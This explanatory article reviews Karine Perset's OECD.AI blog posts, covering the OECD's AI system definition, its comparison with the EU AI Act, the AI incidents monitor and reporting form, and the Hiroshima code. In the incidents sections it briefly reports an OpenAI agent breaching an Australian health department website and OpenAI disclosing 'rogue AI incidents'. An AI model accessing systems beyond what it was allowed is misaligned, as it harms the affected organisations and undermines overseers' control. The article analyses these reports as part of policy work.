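# Karine Perset's writing on the OECD.AI Wonk blog

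## The blog, its author and the posts that carry her name

The AI Wonk is the blog of the AI Policy Observatory, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s website for data and analysis on artificial intelligence. Karine Perset is deputy head of the OECD division that works on AI and other emerging digital technologies. Since February 2022 she has signed at least eleven posts on the blog, all with co-authors. Most explain the OECD's own work to people unlikely to read its formal documents. They cover how the OECD classifies AI systems, why it revised its AI principles, how it tracks the harm that AI systems cause, and what companies tell it about their safety practices. Sometimes the same officials drafted both the formal document and the post about it. The wording of the two can be close, but their standing differs considerably because of how the OECD approves texts.

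### How the OECD makes its texts

The OECD is an intergovernmental body based in Paris, with 38 member countries. It collects statistics, compares national policies and sets standards that its members agree on by consensus. Its permanent staff, the Secretariat, does most of the drafting. Delegates from member countries discuss the drafts in committees and working parties, and either approve them there or send them to the Council, the governing body on which every member has a seat.

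In the background to its Recommendation on AI, the OECD (2024) traces its work on AI to a technology forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. Perset and Nishigata (2018) presented *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides, to a network of parliamentarians in October 2018. The slides listed three projects under way: an analytical report, a policy observatory and principles to encourage trust in AI. The two officials put a question mark after "Council Recommendation" because it was still undecided whether the principles would end up in one.

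On 22 May 2019 the Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Recommendation, which contains the ten OECD AI Principles. Five describe trustworthy AI, under headings such as transparency, robustness and accountability, and five advise governments on matters such as research, computing capacity, skills and international cooperation. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, explains that the Principles are non-binding so that each government can fit them into its own rules. They still carry political weight because governments have endorsed them and the Secretariat cannot change the wording alone.

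Member countries must agree again to change the Recommendation. The Council had told the responsible committee to report on it within five years. According to the OECD's November 2023 post, *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, member countries decided that the definition of an AI system could not wait for the full report and agreed on new wording for it first. They revised the Principles more broadly in May 2024.

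Policy papers rank below the Recommendation. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which Perset wrote with her OECD colleague Luis Aranda, proposes names for events in which AI systems cause harm or could plausibly do so. Its drafting is unusually well documented. Experts discussed early versions in informal workshops between July and October 2022. In November, the Secretariat took a concept note to the Working Party on AI Governance, where national delegates sit. The staff then compared more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An expert group, with co-chairs from the European Commission, the White House, the US standards institute NIST and the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, reviewed the text at six meetings, and the working party discussed it at five. Business, civil society and trade unions commented through their representative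 bodies at the OECD. On 14 March 2024, the Digital Policy Committee approved the paper in writing and declassified it, the OECD's term for clearing a document for release. The paper came out in May.

So although two staff members wrote the paper, it had been before governments for well over a year. That was a real check on its contents, but a country that approved the paper had not promised to use it. Perset and Aranda label each definition "draft" and leave every jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

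A blog post carries no comparable record of meetings and approvals. It goes out under its authors' names, with a disclaimer at the foot.

### The observatory, the blog and Perset's job

The OECD opened the observatory, known as OECD.AI, in 2020. Its best-known part is a database of national AI policies that covers almost 70 countries. The site also has an AI incident monitor, a catalogue of tools for building trustworthy AI, and the OECD's papers on AI. The OECD convenes an associated network of more than 350 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, who work in thematic groups. They contribute to the policy papers, and many of the blog's writers come from the network.

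The OECD presents *The AI Wonk* as a place for members of this network and guest contributors to share their experience and research in an "ongoing conversation about the OECD AI Principles". In July 2026, Paula Goldman set out the software company Salesforce's view of a reporting scheme that the OECD runs for the G7. In September, an OECD working group wrote about government agencies that let AI agents act for them. Contributors can argue on the blog for policies in which they have an interest, and Perset's posts appear in the same list and format as theirs.

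Karine Perset's profile on OECD.AI describes her as an "AI Wonk contributor", and she oversees the observatory that publishes the blog. She also oversees the expert network, a forum on emerging technologies and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an initiative of governments that combined with the OECD's AI work in 2024. She previously advised the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, and before that was counsellor to the OECD's director for science, technology and industry.

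Perset's rank changed over the years she was posting. An older conference biography, OECD's *Karine Perset*, lists her as an economist and policy analyst who administers the observatory. By 2022 she headed the OECD's AI Unit, according to the World Economic Forum's *3 women in AI who are helping bridge the gender equity gap* (2022). The speaker list for the OECD's *2024 GPAI Summit Serbia* (2024) lists her as acting head of the whole division in December 2024, and she still held that post in September 2025. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, who came from Denmark's mission to the United Nations, has led the division since January 2026, with Perset as deputy. A post from 2025 is thus the work of the division's most senior official and is harder to read as one employee's private view.

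### What the disclaimer covers

According to the blog's disclaimer, the opinions in a post are "solely those of the authors" and may differ from the official position of the OECD, GPAI and their member countries. This makes sense for guests from companies or universities, but it is odd for staff describing their employer's projects, since they know the official view especially well and in many cases drafted it.

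The two OECD posts on the definition of an AI system show the difficulty. In the November 2023 post, the writers use "we" for the organisation, recalling that "We published the definition on LinkedIn" and that the number of comments surprised them. *What is AI?*, from March 2024, says "we decided not to define 'AI'", although the decision was part of a process that the post attributes to OECD countries. This later post came out a day after the OECD (2024) released the explanatory memorandum that interprets the definition, and it reproduces whole passages of the memorandum. A single page can contain a definition approved by governments, extracts from an official paper and non-binding remarks, with the disclaimer below them all.

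A disclaimer by itself also does not separate the blog from the formal documents. The Secretariat's December 2024 report on the trial run of the G7 reporting scheme has a similar one, stating that its positions do not necessarily reflect the official views of OECD members, the G7 or the Italian presidency that published it. Such disclaimers protect governments from commitments they have not made. They do not affect whether a statement is accurate or make the writer independent.

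The larger problem with using the posts as evidence is their lack of independence. The November 2023 post ends with the claim that the new wording reinforces the OECD's "foundational position in the international AI governance landscape". This shows what the organisation wanted, but it is worth little as a judgement on the definition because the OECD has an obvious stake in the answer. Staff posts are good sources for what the OECD did, in what order, and why it thought the work necessary, but assessing whether the work succeeded requires sources outside the organisation.

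### The posts

Perset's name appears on the following posts.

| Date | Written with | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2022 | Jack Clark, Marko Grobelnik, Dewey Murdick | The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems |
| 20 May 2024 | Juraj Čorba, Yoichi Iida, Audrey Plonk | The revised OECD AI Principles |
| 23 July 2024 | Audrey Plonk, Sara Fialho Esposito | The pilot of the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework |
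| 20 January 2025 | Luis Aranda | A review of 2024 |
| 14 February 2025 | Lee Tiedrich, Sara Fialho Esposito | Intellectual property and the data used to train AI |
| 4 March 2025 | Bénédicte Rispal, Luis Aranda, John Leo Tarver | Reporting AI incidents |
| 4 June 2025 | Yuko Harayama | A GPAI workshop on innovation in Tokyo |
| 25 September 2025 | Audrey Plonk | Findings from the first Hiroshima reports |
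| 26 November 2025 | Gosia Nikowska | The European Union's Coordinated Plan on AI |
| 18 February 2026 | Audrey Plonk, Sara Rendtorff-Smith | The OECD at the India AI Impact Summit |
| 18 March 2026 | Anna Pietikäinen | Regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision |

Six of the eleven date from 2025, when Perset was acting head. They are short, with most taking three to six minutes to read by the OECD's estimate and only the piece on sandboxes reaching ten. Her most frequent co-author is Audrey Plonk, with four posts. Plonk is the deputy director who supervised the incidents paper, so these posts have the backing of the division's management despite the disclaimer. Aranda, Perset's co-author on that paper, also signed the post on incidents. Its full title, as listed on John Leo Tarver's profile page, begins *From deepfake scams to biased AI*.

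Other co-authors came from outside the Secretariat. Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Grobelnik works at the Jozef Stefan Institute. Čorba and Iida are officials of the Slovak and Japanese governments. Their post on the revised Principles differs from the rest because governments approve OECD texts, and here their officials explained one together with the Secretariat staff who draft them. It would be wrong to present a single sentence from a co-written post as Perset's opinion. Her name comes first on only two of the posts, the review of 2024 and the piece on sandboxes, and even there the order of names is weak evidence of who wrote what.

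Authorship is less certain for the two posts on the definition. The Living Library, a digest of writing on governance, credits the November 2023 post to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, while the Digital Government Hub, an online catalogue, lists it under OECD (2023). Citing both as OECD posts is safest.

### Perset in her own voice

Interviews and talks offer a partial check on the co-written posts because Perset speaks for herself in them. The fullest is *Karine Perset helps governments understand AI*, which TechCrunch published on 2 March 2024 in a series on women in AI. Asked for the most pressing issues, she named three. She said policymakers and technologists need to understand each other better, and that the advances in generative AI of late 2022 had caught many people unprepared even though some researchers expected them. She called it "mission-critical" for countries writing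 different rules to make them work together. She also said governments had to track AI incidents so that data on past ones could help prevent repeats.

The last two of these recur throughout the posts of the following two years. The first shows in her choice of co-authors on the blog, starting with Clark and Grobelnik on a 2022 post. Her concern with compatible rules also predates the interview. In *OECD & Trustworthy AI*, her slides for a talk in Brussels, Perset (2022) called it urgent to make safeguards interoperable across borders and warned against regulating too much as well as too little. She therefore stresses compatible rules when she speaks alone as well as in the joint posts.

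She is no more critical of the OECD's record in person than in print. She told TechCrunch that the 2019 Principles had been "quite prescient" and that the observatory's data and reports had become authoritative for many policymakers. The first claim is partly right, since the headings of 2019 still cover most of what governments argue about. But member countries had rewritten the definition of an AI system only four months before the interview, partly to take account of generative AI, and less than three months after it they revised the Principles to deal better with safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information. To show how demand had grown, she said that a handful of countries had national AI initiatives around 2016, and that by 2024 the observatory documented more than 1,000 initiatives in nearly 70 jurisdictions. These figures measure government activity, but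 not how much of it followed from the OECD's advice or did any good.

She was more open about what remained unsettled, saying that governments had not agreed on how to protect people from deepfakes and other synthetic media, and that users would have to get better at checking sources themselves. She also said that the OECD "can't do it alone". In an earlier interview with the Rathenau Instituut, *Policy experiments are important to provide controlled and transparent AI systems*, she encouraged joint work with United Nations bodies. The title refers to policy experiments, a subject that the post on sandboxes took up several years later.

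By September 2025, when the legal scholar Kevin Werbach interviewed Perset for his podcast, The Road to Accountable AI, the argument for compatible rules had come to rest partly on how the technology spreads. According to the summary of the episode, *Karine Perset* (2025), common algorithms are spreading through every sector and creating risks that countries share, so governments without aligned safeguards may repeat one another's mistakes. In the summary, she also describes how hard it is to reconcile national approaches while building common tools, including a global framework for reporting incidents and more than 250 indicators of countries' progress with AI. Common tools require agreement on what they apply to, and the OECD had started with the term "AI system".

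## What counts as an AI system

The OECD defined "AI system" in its 2019 Recommendation, and its Council replaced that definition in November 2023. Both the old and new definitions begin with "a machine-based system", but the other clauses changed.

| Clause | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input | no mention | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
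| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Environment | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Behaviour in use | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD explained the change in its November 2023 post, *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*. In the 2019 text, people define a system's objectives, but these can also be implicit, either in rules people write or in what a system learns. For example, developers train a language model to predict the next word, yet much of what it goes on to do comes from the text and feedback it learned from. The clause on input reflects the fact that a system depends on what people or other machines feed into it.

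The word "content" makes clear that the definition covers generative AI. This was mostly a clarification, since a language model's text is already a series of next-word predictions. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" for clarity, because pairing "real" with "virtual" implied that virtual environments were unreal, and to match other international texts. It added "adaptiveness" because some systems keep changing after release, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice.

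Most of these edits settle doubts about systems that nearly everyone already called AI. The exception is the word "infers", which became the main test of what else the definition covers.

### What the March 2024 post adds

*What is AI?*, the post that accompanied the explanatory memorandum, says in its introduction that there is no clear line between AI and other software, only a continuum of features. What people consider AI also changes over time. Optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text, was once considered AI, but most people no longer think of it that way, even though it uses textbook AI methods.

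The post sorts objectives into four overlapping kinds. A developer can program an objective directly, as with a game-playing system that maximises a score. An objective can be implicit in a rule, such as stopping at a red light, when the code doesn't mention the purpose of avoiding accidents. It can also be implicit in training data, as when a language model learns to imitate human writing. Finally, the objective may not be fully known at the start, as with a recommender that gradually learns what a user prefers. The post acknowledges more openly than its predecessor that engineers may not know which objectives the training data contain.

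The March post also widens the meaning of "infer" to include the build phase, when developers derive a model from data. Engineers normally use "inference" for the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output, and the November post had used it in that sense.

This matters for any system that developers train once and then leave unchanged, including most language models. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed while people use it. The model answers every prompt by the same procedure, so a lawyer could argue that it inferred *how* to generate outputs during training and never does so in use. Counting the build phase means the model qualifies even if it learns nothing after release. But because the OECD wrote "also", the everyday engineering sense still counts, and a pocket calculator would arguably qualify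 under that sense alone.

The 2023 definition only mentions adaptiveness, but the post explains why a one-off certificate is not enough for systems that keep learning. A safety check made at release may no longer hold once the system has adapted. To be certain, a developer would have to vouch for every future version under every possible stream of new data, which is far harder than testing a fixed product. Automated tests during adaptation can help, for instance by checking that a system certified as fair has not become biased.

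The four kinds of objectives, the wider sense of "infer" and the warning about adaptation come from the memorandum, while the remarks on the continuum come from the post's introduction.

### Alignment with the EU and Japan

The November post also gives a strategic reason for the revision, which was to align the OECD's definition with rules then taking shape in the European Union and Japan. This aim is also in the memorandum. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) quotes the memorandum's intention to "support broad alignment" with processes under way in the EU. The closing claim about the OECD's own standing appears only in the post.

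That claim has some basis. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature, and traced most official definitions back to the OECD. They describe its relationship with the EU as a feedback loop, in which the OECD took the draft AI Act into account when revising its definition, and the final Act then adopted wording closer to the OECD's. The close match is therefore a diplomatic success for the OECD but weak evidence that the wording is right, because neither body reached it independently.

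### Three examples

The definition is easier to judge when applied to particular cases, such as a language model, a hand-written rule that stops a car at a red light, and a spreadsheet formula that adds up a column of sales.

| Clause | Language model | Traffic rule | Spreadsheet formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objective | Implicit in the training data | Implicit in the rule | Implicit in the formula |
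| Infers how to generate outputs | Yes, in training | Doubtful, since a person wrote the rule | Only in the loosest sense |
| Output | Content | A decision to stop | A total |
| Can influence an environment | Yes, through its readers | Yes, through the brakes | Yes, if a manager acts on the total |
| Autonomy and adaptiveness | Some autonomy, usually no adaptation | Acts without a driver, never adapts | Recalculates unprompted, never adapts |

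All three pass nearly every test, and almost everything turns on "infers".

The traffic rule is harder to classify than it looks because the March post uses a red-light rule as an example of an implicit objective. The OECD deliberately includes symbolic AI, in which people supply the knowledge and the machine reasons with it. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, and it found good moves by examining how the game might continue. An instruction to stop at red involves no such reasoning, so it has a weak claim to be an AI system on its own. A driving system that includes the rule but also recognises lights and plans a route clearly qualifies.

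The formula has a weaker claim to being an AI system, since a person specified every step. But if the user adds a trendline, the spreadsheet fits a straight line to past sales and extends it into next year, using a slope and starting point that come from data. In the build-phase sense, the spreadsheet has derived a very small model, and the definition offers no way to tell whether two numbers are enough.

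### Is the definition too broad?

People outside government ran into this problem early in 2024, when the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was drafting a counterpart for AI and had borrowed the OECD's wording. In a thread on its forum, *Is the definition of "AI system" by the OECD too broad?*, Shuji Sado objected that many of the simpler systems it covers are just programs. Another participant, fontana, imagined two spam filters that do the same job, one with machine learning and the other with ordinary code. Calling both AI systems doesn't explain what makes AI different, but it is hard to see which words in the definition would exclude one and not the other.

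The OECD replies in the March post that the definition is meant to include simple systems as well as complex ones. Simple systems can still carry risk, although it may be easier to show that they are safe. Anyone who uses the definition in a specific context may need extra criteria to narrow it. This is reasonable for a text that, according to the OECD, is meant to establish what counts as an AI system for the Recommendation. Covering too much does little harm because the Recommendation is voluntary, whereas a law has to specify who must comply.

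The EU's AI Act tests the reply, because it attaches legal duties to a definition very close to the OECD's. The one difference in structure is where autonomy appears. The OECD text mentions it in a separate sentence about how systems vary, while the Act puts it in the main clause and keeps the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) therefore treat autonomy as a necessary condition. This condition excludes little, because a system still qualifies if a person types in every input, as long as it produces the output by itself. Adaptiveness is optional, because under the Act a system only "may" exhibit it, so the guidelines rule out a reading offered in the open-source thread, that the word "adaptiveness" exempts systems built on fixed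 rules.

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, does the most to narrow the definition. It excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons" but includes systems that infer from knowledge people have encoded. The Commission has tried to separate the two with examples. It excludes ordinary spreadsheets and database filters, and therefore the sales formula, but includes early medical expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules supplied by doctors.

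The Commission and the OECD define an AI system in nearly the same way, but their examples lead to opposite answers about the chess computer Deep Blue. The Commission excludes as a "classical heuristic" a chess program that searches ahead with the minimax method and scores positions by a formula. Deep Blue worked in essentially that way, on a much larger scale, and the OECD had used it a year earlier as an example of complex reasoning in an AI system.

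Banks had more at stake because the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, and many banks decide whom to lend to with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that estimates the chance of default from factors such as income and missed payments. Bertuzzi (2025), writing for the news service MLex, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over this method had delayed the guidelines. Bertuzzi also reported that the draft guidelines, which appeared on 6 February 2025, excluded systems based on logistic regression, as banks had asked.

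The text is less clear than that. It excludes systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods", including logistic regression, because such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out that this contradicts the recital, which says that the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing. The council also read the exclusion as limited to optimisation, so that a regression model that helps decide who receives public benefits would remain covered. It rightly criticised the suggestion that long use of a method indicates that it is basic, since age has no bearing on how a system works. In *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (2025), lawyers writing on the blog Technology's Legal Edge called it arbitrary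 to exclude simple statistical models while including neural networks that do much the same thing on a larger scale. The version that the Commission adopted in July 2025 kept the disputed passages.

Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, offer a more orderly way to think about the boundary. They grade systems by how far data shape the path from input to output:

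- At level 0, people specify everything in advance.
- At level 1, people choose the form of the equation and data supply the numbers.
- At level 2, data also select among structures that people have prepared, for instance by deciding which factors to include.
- At level 3, data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
- At level 4, the system also learns its own way of representing the input, as deep neural networks do.

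The sales formula belongs at level 0, the trendline and plain logistic regression at level 1, and the language model at level 4. The scale does not cover the knowledge-based systems that the recital also includes, so it cannot show whether Deep Blue counts as an AI system.

Poretschkin and Naeven find that systems at level 3 and above clearly meet the Act's definition. Level 1 could be in or out, depending on how one reads the Commission's passage on regression, and level 2 lies between. They also show why looking at a model without considering how it was made can mislead. One of their credit scorecards deducts 29 points from an applicant who has been 30 to 59 days late with a payment at least twice. The points came from data, though the scorecard looks like a table that a loan officer wrote. Whether it "infers" depends on the whole process that produced it, including how many of the choices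 were made by human experts.

The OECD was right that lawmakers could narrow the definition, but narrowing it by technique has worked badly. The Act does better when it narrows by use. Its duties depend on what a system is for, so most AI systems face none. The March post suggested something similar when it singled out decisions on public benefits as a context of special concern. Lenders whose scorecards fall under the Act have some time to prepare, because amendments adopted by the European Parliament postpone the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

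The reply has a drawback that neither post mentions. In November 2023 the OECD argued that a single definition would let rules work together across borders, and in April 2024 OECD slides by Perset and Jerry Sheehan, who headed the directorate, paired "common definitions" with interoperability. If each jurisdiction adds its own criteria, governments can adopt the same definition and still disagree about which products it covers, which is what a company that sells a scorecard in several countries needs to know.

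### From "is it AI?" to "what kind?"

The *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* predates the revised definition, but it provides a way to tell AI systems apart, which a broad definition does not. Perset, Clark, Grobelnik and Murdick introduced the framework in their OECD post of February 2022, five days before its release. A committee of member countries had approved the full report, OECD (2022), in January.

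The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems describes a system along five dimensions. "People & Planet" covers who uses the system, whom it affects, whether they can opt out and what it means for their rights. "Economic Context" covers the sector and setting, "Data & Input" what goes into the system, "AI Model" how it works, and "Task & Output" what it does. The post's best example is facial recognition, which is a convenience when it unlocks a phone but can threaten human rights in other settings. The technique may be almost identical, so a test based on technique alone would not distinguish the two uses.

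The framework can identify a system's effects on people, which the definition cannot. A bank's scorecard, for example, is a small statistical formula that would look unremarkable under "AI Model" but would stand out under "People & Planet", because applicants can seldom avoid it and a low score can keep them from getting a home. A regulator who started with "People & Planet" would spend less time on whether logistic regression "infers", as the definition requires.

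The four authors expected the framework to support inventories of AI systems, a later method for assessing risk and a common format for reporting incidents. They noted that a British exercise in classifying healthcare systems had already built on it. They also took a policy position, calling on governments to agree minimum standards for data use and transparency.

Any such scheme is useful only if different people classify the same system in the same way. According to a separate OECD post, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tested several candidate frameworks for this consistency. The test was sensible but not fully independent, because Murdick directed the center, co-wrote the post introducing the framework and spoke at its launch, which Perset moderated.

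Another complaint about the OECD's terms is that they blur the line between a model and a system. Sun and colleagues trace the word "model" through successive OECD texts. In 2019 it meant a representation of the world outside the system, and a separate component, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs. The 2022 framework merged the two under "AI model" for simplicity. The 2024 memorandum used the word for a component of a system, for a representation and for almost any function from inputs to outputs. The March post acknowledges that interpretations of "model" differ and defines it as a core component that a system uses to make inferences.

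This criticism of the supporting documents is fair, but it applies less to the definition itself, which never uses the word "model". The difference between models and systems matters because the AI Act gives their providers different duties. Sun and colleagues cite Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The data protection authority lifted the ban after OpenAI changed what it disclosed to users of the service, but the underlying model may already have absorbed the personal data at issue. Sun and colleagues propose a clearer distinction, in which a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system is the model plus everything else needed to use it, including an interface.

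Some contributors to the open-source thread feared that the word "system" would create a loophole that let companies call a model "open" while denying that it was a system. A defender of the OECD's term replied that a model's parameters are of little use by themselves, and that thinking about the whole system had helped the group list what else people need to run, study and change it.

AI agents make the distinction harder to avoid, since an agent usually combines a language model with tools, stored information and permission to act. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) builds on the 2023 definition and maps the features commonly attributed to agents onto its clauses. This gives governments a shared vocabulary for what an agent is, but when an agent causes harm, they will still have to decide whether the fault lies in the model or in what a company built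 around it.

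## Reporting AI incidents and company practices

Perset (2022) argued for tracking AI incidents before the OECD had a tool to do it. In *Tracking AI incidents can help protect citizens from the risks of AI*, she wrote that governments needed facts about what had gone wrong, and where, before they could write good laws. Her examples included biased algorithms, systems that influence how people vote, and self-driving cars involved in fatal accidents. She thought no country could deal with these risks alone, but admitted that governments were "having a hard time agreeing on what constitutes an AI incident".

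The OECD released a trial version of its AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) in 2023, while experts were still working on that question. The OECD post announcing it contains several of Perset's sentences from 2022 almost unchanged, along with a warning that incidents in the media are "only the tip of the iceberg".

### Incidents and hazards

The definitions followed in May 2024. Perset and Aranda proposed that an AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

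- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a self-driving car running a red light on an empty street is a hazard, while one hitting a cyclist is an incident.

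"Indirectly" covers cases where a person uses an AI tool to cause harm, such as fraud. "Plausibly" has no probability threshold or time limit, so a hazard can be anything from a near miss to a concern about the next decade.

### How AIM turns news into records

AIM, which the OECD has since renamed the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, applies these definitions to the news automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

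1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event. AIM retrieves the groups tagged with AI-related concepts.
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
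4. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title, summary, type of harm, severity and other details.
5. The system finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The process runs daily on events from the previous one to four days. Later articles about the same scandal are likely to be recorded as separate events, so a slow-moving scandal can be counted more than once. None of the published steps includes a human check of the results, and the OECD states that it does not verify the articles.

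In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 records. Recent hazard records included a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed US ban on Chinese data-centre components. These arguably fit the definition of a hazard but don't describe failures that an engineer could investigate.

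Other entries contain errors or misleading dates. According to the summary of one from Hyderabad, hackers using AI agents had caused significant financial fraud, yet the explanation below it classifies the event as a hazard because no harm had occurred. An entry dated 10 November concerns an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian health department website in June, but the November news was the government's plan for a regulator. AIM does print the model's reasons for each label, which makes such mistakes easy to find.

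### A scam on the reporting form

News articles often lack the details an investigator needs, so the OECD also designed a standard form for reporting incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification framework, its portal on product recalls, AIM, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps, making 29 in total, of which only seven are mandatory.

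Perset, Rispal, Aranda and Tarver introduced the framework on the blog the day after the paper's date. Their post, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, opens with a woman who believed she was in touch with Brad Pitt and sent fraudsters €830,000. The table lists the form's main fields, filled in with details from the post. Asterisks mark the mandatory fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title* | Brad Pitt deepfake scam |
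| Description* | Fraudsters used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to pose as the actor and ask for money |
| How the AI system relates to the incident* | Intentional misuse |
| Submitter* | Someone with partial knowledge of the case |
| Supporting material* | None in the post |
| Severity* | Incident, or perhaps serious incident |
| Type of harm* | Economic and psychological |
| Amount of harm | €830,000 |
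| Date | 2024 |
| Country | Not given |
| AI system and its developer | Not given |
| Affected group | Consumers |
| Task of the AI system | Content generation |
| Autonomy | None, since people ran the scam |

The form records the harm well but says little about its cause. The fields for the AI system and its developer are optional, so a report can be complete without identifying the product. This is reasonable, because victims seldom know which tool made a fake video, and requiring an answer would prevent many of them from reporting. But reports that don't name the product cannot do much to identify high-risk systems, one of the framework's main purposes. The form also has no specific field for the website where the fraudsters found the victim or the bank that sent the money, although either might have been able to stop the fraud. Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to make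 more fields mandatory.

Severity is harder to judge. The scale's five levels, from lowest to highest, are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The form doesn't set an amount at which a financial loss becomes serious, so two officials could easily grade this scam differently.

In another of the post's examples, a firm paid a six-figure fine after its system excluded women over 55 and men over 60. This system may not have been AI, because two fixed age limits look like a rule someone wrote by hand.

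### What the post claims beyond the paper

In the formal paper, Perset and colleagues propose that countries align how they report incidents while keeping "flexibility in how they respond". In the post, the four authors promise much more. They write that the framework helps policymakers "align their responses", and they list the alignment of regulatory approaches among its benefits. Nothing in the 29 criteria would bring about this alignment.

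They also write that identifying risky systems early will allow "preemptive interventions for major harms". The paper offers no guidance on preventing or correcting harm and calls for national authorities to test the framework first. The post leaves out hazards, even though near misses are the obvious evidence to use for acting early.

Perset and colleagues expected the public to test the form by submitting incidents to AIM. In December 2026 the OECD still described the submission process as under development. The OECD has used criteria from the framework to label news stories, but this is a weak test because the form is meant for people who know things journalists do not.

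### What press counts can show

The OECD acknowledges that AIM probably contains only a subset of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and corporate disclosures, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Journalists also learn of some incidents late. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI rated two of the four incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

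A database's incident total depends as much on how it counts as on what it covers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when the AI Incident Database, whose editors review each case, held 1,460 incidents. The two probably draw on many of the same sources, so AIM's larger total is not evidence that the AI Incident Database has missed thousands of comparable harms.

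Trends are also hard to interpret. When the OECD launched AIM, it announced that incidents were "increasing rapidly worldwide". *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation about the monitor, reports that the number was still rising but that incidents had remained a stable share of AI-related events. By November 2026, the OECD was reporting on AIM's home page that the share had fallen. The share is a better measure than the raw count because it accounts for growth in AI news overall, but a run of product launches would lower it even if harm stayed the same. To estimate how risky AI systems are, the OECD would need to compare the number of incidents with how much people use the systems.

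The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's records into 14 themes and finds that some are increasing as a share of coverage, some come and go, and others are declining. A theme's share can decline even while its number of incidents grows. The paper cautiously treats the results as changes in media attention, which is a better description of AIM than the March 2025 post's statement that incidents "grow in scale and complexity".

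### The Hiroshima code and its reports

Companies know far more about their systems than journalists do, and the OECD's other reporting scheme asks them directly. It is based on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 group of large democracies agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The code has 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
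2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on reducing risks.
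9. Develop AI for major problems such as climate change and health.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) traces the reporting scheme to the G7's Trento Declaration of March 2024, after which the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire in mid-2024, and Perset, Plonk and Fialho Esposito wrote about the pilot on the blog that July. Companies, academics, civil society and research institutions contributed to the design. The final version covers the code's 11 actions under seven themes and went live on 7 February 2025.

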